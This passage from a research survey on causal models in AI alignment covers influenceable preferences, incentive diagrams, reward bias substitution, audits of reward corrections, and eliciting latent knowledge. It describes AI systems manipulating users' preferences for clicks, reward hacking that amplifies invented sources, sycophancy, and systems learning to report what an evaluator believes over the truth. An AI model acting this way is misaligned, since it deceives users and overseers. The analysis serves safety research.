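An AI system may cause such changes itself. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual model of reinforcement learning to cover this. The usual model has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a can affect both the world and the person, and each cognitive state has its own reward function:

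T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) and R_θ(s, a, s′)

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he naturally is or returns him to that state. Bob's rewards depend on his cognitive state:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

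Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's rewards as he experiences them. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30. Showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 at first, then 100 twice, for a total of 100. The system will therefore convert Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead, even though he objects at the start.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count:

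| Standard for judging the system's behaviour | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | The system may gain by making people easier to satisfy. |
| Final preferences | Earlier objections count for nothing. |
| Initial preferences | The system may lock them in, or pursue a goal the person has come to hate. |
| Preferences the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on these, and may still influence them. |
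| Preferences at each moment, with a ban on altering how they develop | Often, only doing nothing is allowed. |
| Current preferences, looking one step ahead | The system is less capable and may still use clickbait. |
| One privileged set of preferences | Somebody has to decide which set is correct. |
| No possible version of the person is worse off than if the system did nothing | Often, only doing nothing is allowed. |

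The problem with using initial preferences is clearest in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him in that life, however unhappy he is.

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time roughly follow the first of these standards. Chatbot training can resemble the second, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

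The choice is harder because a different story can have the same rewards and transitions as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy, she is glad of them and wants them even for times when she is tired. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, yet a rule that uses only the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike. A developer who learned the causal model perfectly therefore still couldn't determine from it which influence is acceptable.

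The examples are deliberately simple, and they show that each standard can fail, but not how often it does. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's reward functions can't directly evaluate a change from one set of preferences to another, though such evaluations might distinguish the cases. For example, the model can't represent Diana wanting to become someone who enjoys exercise. Adding preferences about such changes would help, although a system might influence those too. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people often help each other acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences.

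### Tracing the incentive to influence people

A developer can at least find out whether a design gives the system a reason to influence people. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with special nodes for the system's decision and for its utility, the quantity it maximises. Their diagram of a recommender system contains these paths:

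posts → clicks

posts → user's opinion → clicks

The system chooses the posts, and clicks are its utility. The second path, from posts through the user's opinion to clicks, creates a possible instrumental control incentive, meaning the system could gain clicks by changing the user's opinion. For example, posts that provoke strong emotions may make users' clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, an incentive to control a variable is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

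To remove the incentive to change the user's opinions, they propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. Changing the user's actual opinions then doesn't increase the reward, but the system is still rewarded for offering posts the user would like. The predictions must exclude the effect of earlier posts on the user. One option is to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered only that post.

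*Discovering Agents* (2022) explains how this design can fail without any change to the diagram. Developers commonly train click predictors on past data, which include people's reactions to earlier recommendations. If people had reacted differently, the predictor would have been different, and so would the system's choice of posts. The system would then adapt to how its posts change people, although no arrow runs from the user's new opinion to predicted clicks. The paper concludes that this type of analysis is reliable only if the mechanisms outside the system's decisions don't depend on other mechanisms.

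That condition matters for transport too, because replacing one mechanism while keeping the rest assumes that the mechanisms are independent. When a recommender system adapts to its users, a change in how users form opinions also changes which posts the system shows them.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a more general design, which scores each action using the preferences the person would have developed under some default action. If the default is to do nothing, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 at every step, so the system never gains by converting him. By the same calculation, it would never nudge Diana.

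The design removes the incentive to change preferences, but preferences may still change as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested the design in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed them, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw.

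The design is therefore safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Developers also need to know the causal graph, choose a sensible default action, and be able to observe people's preferences. Without further assumptions, experiments can determine the necessary quantities only for effects within a single step, but a simulation can supply the rest. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, a 2020 paper on the same kind of diagram, adds that other variables must not act as proxies. For instance, if a user's mood and opinions change together, a system with a reason to influence mood may also change opinions.

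### Reasons and norms

A broader objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a reward function loses much of their content. It also argues that people can't always put their values on a single scale. Someone torn between a career in music and one in medicine may be unable to rank them, yet not find them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in medicine should settle the matter, but it often wouldn't. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this, because it gives every option a single number.

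Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align AI systems with standards that suit their social roles, such as the standards for a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate these standards. They present this as a research agenda rather than a decisive case.

Parts of the causal approach could survive this objection. A graph can link facts to reasons, and reasons to several values, without combining those values into one reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest learning evaluative concepts as inputs to people's decisions. Hwang et al. take a small step in this direction by using stated reasons, although their method still produces a single score.

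A graph can also express some norms more precisely than a reward can. A norm for recommender systems might forbid getting clicks by changing people's opinions but allow getting them by finding posts people already like. The diagram shows these as separate paths to clicks, so the norm can rule out one and permit the other. Roles might also explain why Bob's case seems different from Diana's, since people expect a personal trainer to push them but don't expect a news feed to change their opinions. But norms change and people disagree about them, so a developer would still have to decide whose agreement counts, and whether the system had influenced it.

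## Optimising against the model and checking the result

Optimising a system against a reward model changes the answers the reward model has to score, even if people's preferences stay the same. A good result on fixed test data is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, for causal reward models as well as ordinary ones.

### How optimisation magnifies rare errors

During reinforcement learning, developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from its starting point. With the standard penalty, the ideal result of the optimisation has a simple form:

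P_new(y | x) ∝ P_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is the question, y is an answer, r is the learned reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the starting model invents a source in 1% of its answers. The reward model wrongly scores these answers 6 points above all the others, but otherwise ranks answers perfectly. Only about 2% of random pairs of the starting model's answers contain exactly one answer with an invented source, so the reward model ranks about 98% of pairs correctly. With β = 1, optimisation multiplies the odds of an invented source by exp(6), or about 400. The optimised model invents a source in 80% of its answers.

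*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that superficial features tend to dominate a reward model's score for kinds of answers that were rare in its training data.

Fixed tests still give some information about how a reward model will perform in use. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduces a benchmark whose scores are a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. For reinforcement learning, it concludes that a good score is necessary but not sufficient, because the outcome also depends on the training setup. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment that trained a separate copy of one language model with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on one benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on another explained less than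 10%.

One reason for such differences is that ranking errors don't all do the same damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some are harmless or even helpful during optimisation. Accuracy measures that took this into account usually predicted the results better, though sometimes still poorly.

### How removing one feature can strengthen another

Developers who find that a reward model favours a spurious feature, such as length, often try to remove that feature from the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, examines what happens when someone then optimises a system against the corrected reward.

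They define a single-feature correction as any change that reduces the reward's reliance on one chosen feature, as measured on a fixed set of test answers. To measure reliance, they find the weighted sum of features that comes closest to the learned reward on those answers. The standard correction subtracts the chosen feature φᵢ multiplied by its weight gᵢ:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − gᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

On the test answers, the weight on φᵢ is now exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged, so a test for the targeted feature on the same data will always show success.

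An example adapted from the paper's theory shows what can go wrong. Suppose the learned reward is L + K + Q, where L is an answer's length, K is how confident it sounds and Q is its quality. People value only Q. In the starting model's answers, each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Longer answers contain more hedges, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. They are also slightly better, so length and quality have a correlation of 0.3. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

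With β = 1, optimisation raises the average of each feature by the sum of its covariances with the features in the reward. For confidence, that is −0.5 from length, 1 from confidence itself and 0 from quality, or 0.5 in total. The other averages follow in the same way:

| Reward | Average length | Average confidence | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| L + K + Q | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| K + Q (length removed) | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

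The correction shortens the answers, as intended, but it also doubles the rise in confidence and lowers quality. The reward for confidence is the same as before, but the correction removed the reward for length, which had limited confidence because long answers contained hedges.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They classify corrections by comparing a system optimised against the corrected reward with one optimised against the original:

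| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

To find out whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a public reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (pieces of words) in an answer, and did four training runs at each setting. They then tested the models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions, and TriviaQA, which has general-knowledge questions without answer options. For TriviaQA, the models also had to state how likely their answer was to be correct.

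| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Stated confidence also became less informative, as the probability that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

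Earlier studies gave reasons to expect confidence to change. They had found that reward models give a higher score to the more confidently stated of two otherwise identical answers, and that language models write longer, more hedged answers when unsure. Miao and colleagues had also tested a length penalty on three other models, and quality still declined late in training, apparently because the models had become too cautious and refused too often.

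The result is a harmful substitution by the paper's definitions, with TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and confidence as the other spurious feature. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while confidence rose by only 4, so it is less clear that the reward for confidence caused the drop. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure how strongly the reward model responded to confidence in the new answers, or whether the models refused more questions. The penalty may have reduced accuracy in another way, such as by discouraging the model from working through a question before answering. The experiment used only one small model, one reward model and one set of training questions. At the highest penalty, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the four runs probably differed a good deal.

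When two features are correlated, optimisation might substitute one for the other, but it won't necessarily do so. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery. In the training experiment, however, the models didn't become significantly more or less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

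### Re-tests of published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published methods for removing length from a reward. Huang and colleagues' calibration method estimates how the score varies with length and subtracts the resulting curve. The other method, from *One Bias After Another*, finds a direction in the reward model's internal representation that corresponds to length and removes it. Three researchers worked on both that paper and the re-test.

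A small language model wrote 64 answers to each question, and five reward models each picked the best one, with and without the corrections. The calibration succeeded on its own terms. Across all the answers to a set of general questions, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model that picks the best answer compares only answers to the same question, and there the correlation became slightly stronger:

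| Average over five reward models | No correction | Calibration | Removing a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of length correlation within each general question | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Strength of length correlation within each maths question | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Maths questions answered correctly | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

On the general questions, an AI judge compared the answers chosen with each correction to those chosen without one. The calibration improved the choices of two reward models and worsened those of two others, with a win rate less than 2 percentage points from 50% in each case. The other method improved the choices of four reward models but worsened those of the fifth, whose answers won 46.2% of comparisons.

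The re-tests didn't measure other spurious features, so they can't distinguish overcorrection from substitution. They also used the calibration's default settings. Calculating the correlation separately for each question would have revealed the problem with the calibration in fixed data too. The re-tests are therefore good evidence that the choice of measurement matters, but weaker evidence that only optimisation can reveal a failure.

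The paper also surveys 30 published works on correcting reward models and similar training methods. None reported enough evidence to certify a successful correction:

| Evidence about the optimised system | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but the work didn't report enough other spurious features | 12 |
| No measurement that isolated the correction's effect on true reward | 13 |

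The evidence for two of the five failures comes from the re-tests above. The group of 12 includes several explicitly causal methods. One of them, CROME, did report changes in length and in refusals of harmless requests. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the optimised system's answers. The survey therefore shows that most corrections are unproven, not that they fail.

### Why fixed test data can't certify a correction

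Better test data cannot solve this problem in general. The first of the paper's two theorems shows that no score calculated only from fixed test data can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true reward of every test answer.

The proof keeps the test data, the rewards and the correction the same, and varies only the starting model. In the example above, removing length changes average confidence by minus the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers. It changes average quality by minus the correlation between length and quality. Four starting models can therefore produce four different outcomes:

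| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The starting model doesn't affect the test data, so every score calculated from those data is the same in all four cases.

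The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, so confidence falls in the second and third cases. Lamparth and colleagues still classify these as contaminated success and substitution, because their definition counts a change in either direction. That definition seems too broad, since reducing an overvalued feature is usually good. The table here reverses the sign of the correlation, which doesn't affect the argument.

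The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It also assumes that the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting model. If they are the starting model's own answers and β is known, a developer can weight each one by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimised system will produce. This works poorly when optimisation favours answers that the starting model rarely gives. In the invented-sources example, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no invented source, and the estimate would then miss the problem.

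Tests that only check rankings also fail to detect changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but optimisation proceeds as though β had doubled. The system then stays closer to its starting point, which can change the true reward.

According to the second theorem, a developer can distinguish the outcomes by adding answers from two systems to the test, one optimised against the original reward and the other against the corrected reward. The developer also needs the true reward and a list of the spurious features. This works because the outcomes are defined only by changes in the average true reward and the average of each spurious feature, which the developer can calculate directly from the two sets of answers.

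This makes the second theorem much less powerful in practice than it sounds. For most language tasks, nobody knows the true reward or has a complete list of spurious features. A comparison of averages can also miss a change that affects only some answers, such as extreme overconfidence on a few questions offset by more caution on others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still lists the question of when it is safe to optimise an imperfect reward among the field's most important open problems.

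### Whether a causal model would avoid the problem

The standard correction removes a correlation measured in test data. A supporter of causal models could argue that it should instead use the feature's direct effect, which is how much the true reward changes when length changes and all other features stay fixed. If length had some real value, for example because longer answers were more complete, the standard correction might remove that value along with the bias, whereas a causal correction would keep it.

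But using the causal effect of length wouldn't prevent substitution. In the example, people don't value length at all, so a causal correction would also remove length's full weight of 1 and leave the reward for confidence in place. A developer couldn't predict the outcome of this correction even with a perfect model of people's preferences, because those preferences are the same for all four starting models in the table above. The developer would also need to know how length, confidence and quality vary together in the system's answers.

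A complete causal model would do better, because it would remove confidence as well as length. To compare the rewards fairly, we can scale each one so that optimisation moves the system equally far from its starting point:

| Reward | Average length | Average confidence | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Length removed | −0.23 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| True reward (quality only) | 0.48 | 0 | 1.61 |

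The true reward gives the best quality and doesn't increase confidence. It does increase length, because better answers are often longer in this example, so longer answers don't prove that a reward is faulty. Without the scaling, the true reward would produce an average quality of only 1.0, compared with 1.3 for the original reward, because it wouldn't move the system as far from its starting point. A developer who compared the two at the same β could wrongly reject a perfect reward.

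The theorems therefore don't rule out a causal solution, but its requirements are demanding. It would have to base the reward only on real causes of the preference, as CROME and CausalRM try to do, and measure those causes accurately. If the measure of quality gives higher scores to confident answers, confidence will still affect the reward even though it isn't in the causal graph. The mechanisms would also have to be correct for the unusual answers that optimisation produces. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot failed because its reward used a relevant variable in the wrong way.

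Such a model is also hard to learn from preferences alone. Lamparth and colleagues assume that some SCM connects the features to the true reward, but argue that preference data don't fully identify it. They instead call a feature spurious if the average true reward doesn't depend on it once the question and all other features are fixed. Preference data don't guarantee any of the three conditions this definition needs to match the causal one: enough overlap in the data, no hidden confounders, and no causal effects that happen to cancel out.

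RRM, the earlier method that CROME was compared with, assumes some of the missing information. It pairs each question with answers written for other questions and labels those answers as worse. Its guarantee holds only if the assumed causal graph and this labelling rule are correct.

The result also depends on the source of the test data. In a simulation where the reward also depended on the square of length, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average length of the test answers. The estimated weight on length fell from 1.0 to −1.4, and the outcome changed from a harmful substitution to a contaminated success. They compare this to the problem of transport, because a correction that works on one dataset may not work on another.

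Even an imperfect causal graph could help a developer choose what to monitor. If the graph had arrows from length to hedging and from hedging to confidence, the developer would have a reason to measure confidence before introducing a length penalty.

### An audit procedure

Lamparth and colleagues turn their results into recommendations for testing a correction. Much of the same procedure can test a new causal reward model against an ordinary one:

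1. **Choose the measurements in advance.** List the features that might change, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Choose a measure of true reward that doesn't rely on the reward model or its scoring rules, such as known correct answers or independent human judgements.
2. **Optimise two systems.** Start both from the same language model, and optimise one against the original reward and the other against the new one. A short reinforcement learning run is enough for a first check, as is picking the best of many answers.
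3. **Compare their answers.** Report the change in true reward and in every listed feature, with its direction and margin of error. Also report how far each system moved from its starting point and how much the reward scores vary, so that readers can separate a change in the reward's direction from a change in its strength.
4. **Repeat with another starting model.** The second model should come from a different family, because the same correction can help one model and harm another. If the correction was estimated from data, try a second source of data too.
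5. **Investigate any loss of true reward.** Try removing only part of the feature, for example a quarter, half or three quarters of its weight. If a partial correction improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature may carry information that people value.

Tracking more features makes the audit more likely to find a substitution, but also more likely to raise a false alarm. If ten independent features haven't changed and each test has a 5% false positive rate, at least one feature will appear to have changed about 40% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they consider a missed substitution worse. A developer who wants to limit false alarms can repeat the test on new answers for any feature that seems to have changed.

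The report should also state which features the audit didn't measure. If the audit tracked length, confidence and sycophancy, a good result means the developer found no substitution among those three, but the system may still have started to invent sources or refuse harmless requests.

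## Deciding whether an explicit causal model is worth building

A developer has to decide whether to build an explicit causal model before an audit can show whether it improves on an ordinary reward model. The decision depends on how much the causal model would cost to build and how much of the same structure a large model would learn anyway.

### What it costs

Moreno Casares accepts that causal methods require a lot of resources, and that even after a model is built, the calculations can quickly become intractable as the model grows. One response is to use causal models only for human preferences. Another is to use them only in new situations and otherwise rely on methods that need fewer resources.

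Restricting the model to preferences greatly reduces the number of graphs to consider. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, but an answer's features come before the reader's reaction, so any arrows between them must run from the features to the reaction. If the developer only needs to know which of ten features directly affect the reward, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities.

The restriction can't be complete, though, because the developer also needs to model some parts of the world. Whether a reader should want citations depends on how often cited answers are correct, and the effect of a length penalty depends on how length and confidence vary together in the system's answers. Switching to causal methods only in new situations also requires the system to recognize them, which it may fail to do.

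*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared an explicit causal method with simpler ones on simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had dropped. Each system had about 25 controls, and an investigator could run 15 experiments to find a fix. A fix counted as working if it achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement. The table shows the results for 54 systems. Causal discovery means estimating a causal graph from data.

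| Method | Systems fixed |
|---|---|
| Try random settings | 13% |
| Causal discovery, then tests | 46% |
| Rank controls by correlation with the output, then test them | 51% |
| Best AI agent (GPT-6 Astra) | 53% |

The last three rows differ by only a few systems, so their order means little. But estimating a graph brought no visible benefit over a simple ranking when both methods could test their guesses. In another part of the benchmark, where each question named the variables of interest, a causal method that chose experiments to suit the question got 96% right, and the best AI agent got 94%. Explicit causal methods can apparently compete with large models once someone has posed a precise question.

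A causal graph may be more useful when part of the situation is hidden. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models of simulated environments with and without a causal graph. The graph didn't reduce errors in new situations when the models could observe everything, but it did help when they could observe only part of the environment or when its layout changed. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so this is mildly encouraging for causal models of them, although human preferences are much more complicated than these environments.

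### Problems that don't need a causal model

The reader who commented on Moreno Casares's second post also warned that many problems look causal but aren't. In the reader's view, a problem is causal if the distribution we care about is larger than the one we have data on. Adapting to a new population meets this definition, but ordinary prediction doesn't. Classical reinforcement learning doesn't either, because nothing confounds the agent's actions. Moreno Casares replied that learning human values might also be a causal problem, because hidden preferences can act as a confounder.

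In the example of the careful and careless writers, a website that only sorts existing answers can put the long ones first, and readers will approve of 82% of them. A causal model would be extra work for no benefit here, even though length has no effect on approval. But if the writers notice the rule and all start padding their answers, approval of long answers falls to 50%, and the website's operators need to know what readers value. Optimising a language model against the rule has much the same effect as telling the writers about it, so training a system against a reward model is usually a causal problem, even if predicting people's choices is not.

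The same reader is still right to object that no method can predict situations without data, because transport works only if the mechanism has stayed the same. If a new technology presents people with something unlike anything they have judged before, there may be no old mechanism to rely on.

### Whether scaling removes causal confusion

When GPT-3 was still a leading example of scaling, some AI safety researchers disputed the idea that a large enough network will learn causal structure by itself, which might make building a causal model unnecessary. Large models learn mostly by minimising their average error on a fixed dataset. If the data leave out a cause, the best prediction depends on how common that cause was where the data came from.

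Suppose the writers and readers on two websites behave as in the earlier example, except that half the writers on site A are careful and only a tenth on site B. Readers approve of 82% of long answers on site A and 50% on site B. A model trained on equal numbers of answers from both, without information about the writer's care or the site, will predict 74% approval for long answers, which is wrong for both sites. Ten times as much data from the same sites would still give 74%. The researchers expected such errors to matter most when a model starts to act, because its actions are interventions that the training data didn't include.

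Critics replied that a network can infer the missing variable. If an answer's wording reveals the website, the model can predict 82% or 50% accordingly. The researchers answered that a model trained on fixed data can generate possible hidden variables but can't confirm which are right. Critics also noted that text contains the results of other people's experiments, and that people learn much of what they know about causes from books. Further training during use might correct the remaining errors. The researchers suspected that it would often teach the model new spurious correlations instead, but they left the question open.

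More recent evidence suggests that large models have learned a lot about causes but still investigate them unreliably. *CAT* (2025) tested a model with 1.1 billion parameters on an artificial task about cancer risk. With a medium amount of training data, the model was 90% accurate on examples similar to that data but did poorly when causal and spurious words were no longer linked. With a large amount, it still attended about equally to causal and spurious words. This supports the argument about scaling data, but the model is tiny by current standards.

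Larger models can draw on knowledge from their training text. According to *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026), language models do well above chance when asked whether one named variable causes another. They rely on that knowledge rather than inference from data, and the training text may have included some of the standard test graphs. But in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Simari and Martinez (2025) tested models on 1,000 medical scenarios that didn't contain enough information to establish a causal link, and every model systematically inferred links anyway.

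Chen and colleagues assigned causal roles to the controls at random, so the models in their benchmark couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. When a question specified the quantity of interest, nine of 17 models reached at least 96% accuracy in at least one setup. They did much worse at repairing systems, where they had to choose what to test. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix and explained the cause correctly in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best at answering causal questions but succeeded at less than 4% of repairs.

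Some of the simulated faults resemble problems in preference learning. In one type, a control improves the reported outcome but not the true one, much as padding a response raises the score a reward model gives it. The three leading models fixed 72–78% of these systems. In another type, a treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, much as technical language pleases experts and puts off patients. These systems also had a second, unrelated fault, and no model fixed more than 6% of them.

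Poor record-keeping explains some of the failures. The standard test gave the models only their latest result and their own notes. When GPT-6 Astra had the full history of its experiments, its success rate rose from 41% to 56%. For now, a large model seems more useful for suggesting possible causes of a preference than for deciding alone which comparisons to collect.

### What a robust agent must have learned

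Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, work out what a system must have learned if it copes with shifts. In their theory, an agent receives a description of a shift and responds with a policy. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent responds optimally to a large enough set of distribution shifts, an observer can reconstruct a causal model from its policies alone. The model includes the graph and the probabilities for everything that affects the agent's utility. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate. The errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and some weak causal links may be missing.

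The proof relies on the points where the agent's best decision changes. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether a reader will approve of an answer the agent can't see. We tell the agent that with probability q, every writer is careful, and that otherwise readers reject everything. Readers approve of 90% of careful answers, so the chance of approval is 0.9q. The agent should predict approval only if this is above 0.5, so q must be above 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. An observer who sees the prediction change at that value of q can calculate the 90% figure without any data from readers.

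Now suppose we also tell the agent that every answer is long, or that every answer is short. Its prediction still changes at 0.56 in both cases, so the observer can conclude that length doesn't affect approval of careful answers. If we tell the agent that the writers are careless instead of careful, it predicts rejection at every value of q, so care affects approval.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

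- The agent copes with shifts in every variable of the environment, including hidden ones, and with random mixtures of these shifts.
- No single policy is best under every shift.
- The agent's decision doesn't change anything in the environment that affects its utility. This is true of most predictions but not of most actions.
- The observer knows the agent's utility function.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change the environment. An earlier version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives the example of a system that turns on a sprinkler to keep grass wet but loses utility if it wastes water. That version requires the observer to know a lot in advance, including every variable, the causal links around the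 decision, and how the decision affects the variables it directly influences.

Other results cover agents that pursue goals over several steps. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an observer can derive a predictive model of a fully observable environment from such an agent's behaviour. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of the first paper's assumptions. In the 2025 result, the model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how much planning the agent's hardest goals require. To halve the error, the agent would have to achieve goals that require four times as much planning.

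Both supporters and critics of explicit causal models can cite these theorems. Richens and Everitt see their result as justifying causal representation learning, because no system can be robust to so many shifts without learning a causal model in some form. A critic can reply that if ordinary training ever produces a robust system, that system will already have learned a causal model, so nobody needs to build one separately.

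However, the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training will produce a robust system. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one, however useful it would be. The reward models that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained on strongly correlated features did poorly on shifted data, so the theorem gives no reason to think they had learned the causes of people's preferences. The theorem also takes the agent's goal as given, so it implies that a system must model human preferences only if those preferences affect its utility, as they do when its task is to predict people's choices.

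*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects to the term "world model" because the theorem shows only that an observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour, not that the agent contains one and uses it to make decisions. Similarly, we can derive a utility function from someone's consistent bets even if they have never calculated one.

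The post also objects that the agent receives a description of each shift, whereas a real system has to detect shifts through its sensors. Richens and Everitt had anticipated this. An agent that can cope without a description can also cope with one by ignoring it, so the theorem still applies. But a real system may fail to detect many shifts, and then it would not be robust enough for the theorem to apply.

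### Getting the knowledge out of a large model

A developer can inspect an explicit graph, but would have to extract any causal knowledge that a large model has learned implicitly. The obvious way is to ask the model, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that one broad kind of training can't guarantee honest answers. The paper calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own beliefs. The hard questions are about latent variables, which the people asking can't observe.

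The main risk is that the system learns to report what its evaluator would believe. Suppose an engineer marks a system's judgments about whether computer programs are correct. If 5% of the programs contain a subtle fault that the engineer always misses, a system that honestly reports every fault gets 95% of the marks, while one that predicts the engineer's verdict gets 100%. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes like these during training, every system that performs optimally under all shifts will be dishonest in this way. Unpredictable mistakes needn't have this effect. If the engineer mismarks a random 5% of programs, both systems get 95%.

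Their main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. An honest system and one that imitates the evaluator then get the same marks in training. A training method that doesn't favour one equally capable system over another may produce either. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely.

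The theorem applies only to training that depends on the system's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on methods that also use information about the system's internals, which might avoid the problem. Inductive biases that favour honest systems might help too. In other respects, their assumptions make the problem easier than it is. They assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. They consider only questions about the values of variables, not about the causal links between them.

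The equivalent risk for preferences is that a system trained on ratings predicts what raters would say, even where the raters misjudge what they or others value. An explicit causal model doesn't remove this risk, because developers would fit it to the same ratings. But if its variables have clear names, a developer might notice an arrow from confident wording to approval and recognise it as a common rating mistake rather than a sign of what people value.

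Asking a large model narrower questions may also help. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) proves that neither fine-tuning nor examples in a prompt can separate very similar causal hypotheses, provided that training hardly changes the network's internal features. It proposes a method in which the language model only predicts the effects of particular interventions and is not used to choose the causal graph. This method outperformed two kinds of fine-tuning by 24% on average, and its advantage grew with the size of the graph. A developer could ask a model how readers would react to a shorter version of an answer, then check some of its predictions with real readers.

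### Representing preferences without pursuing them

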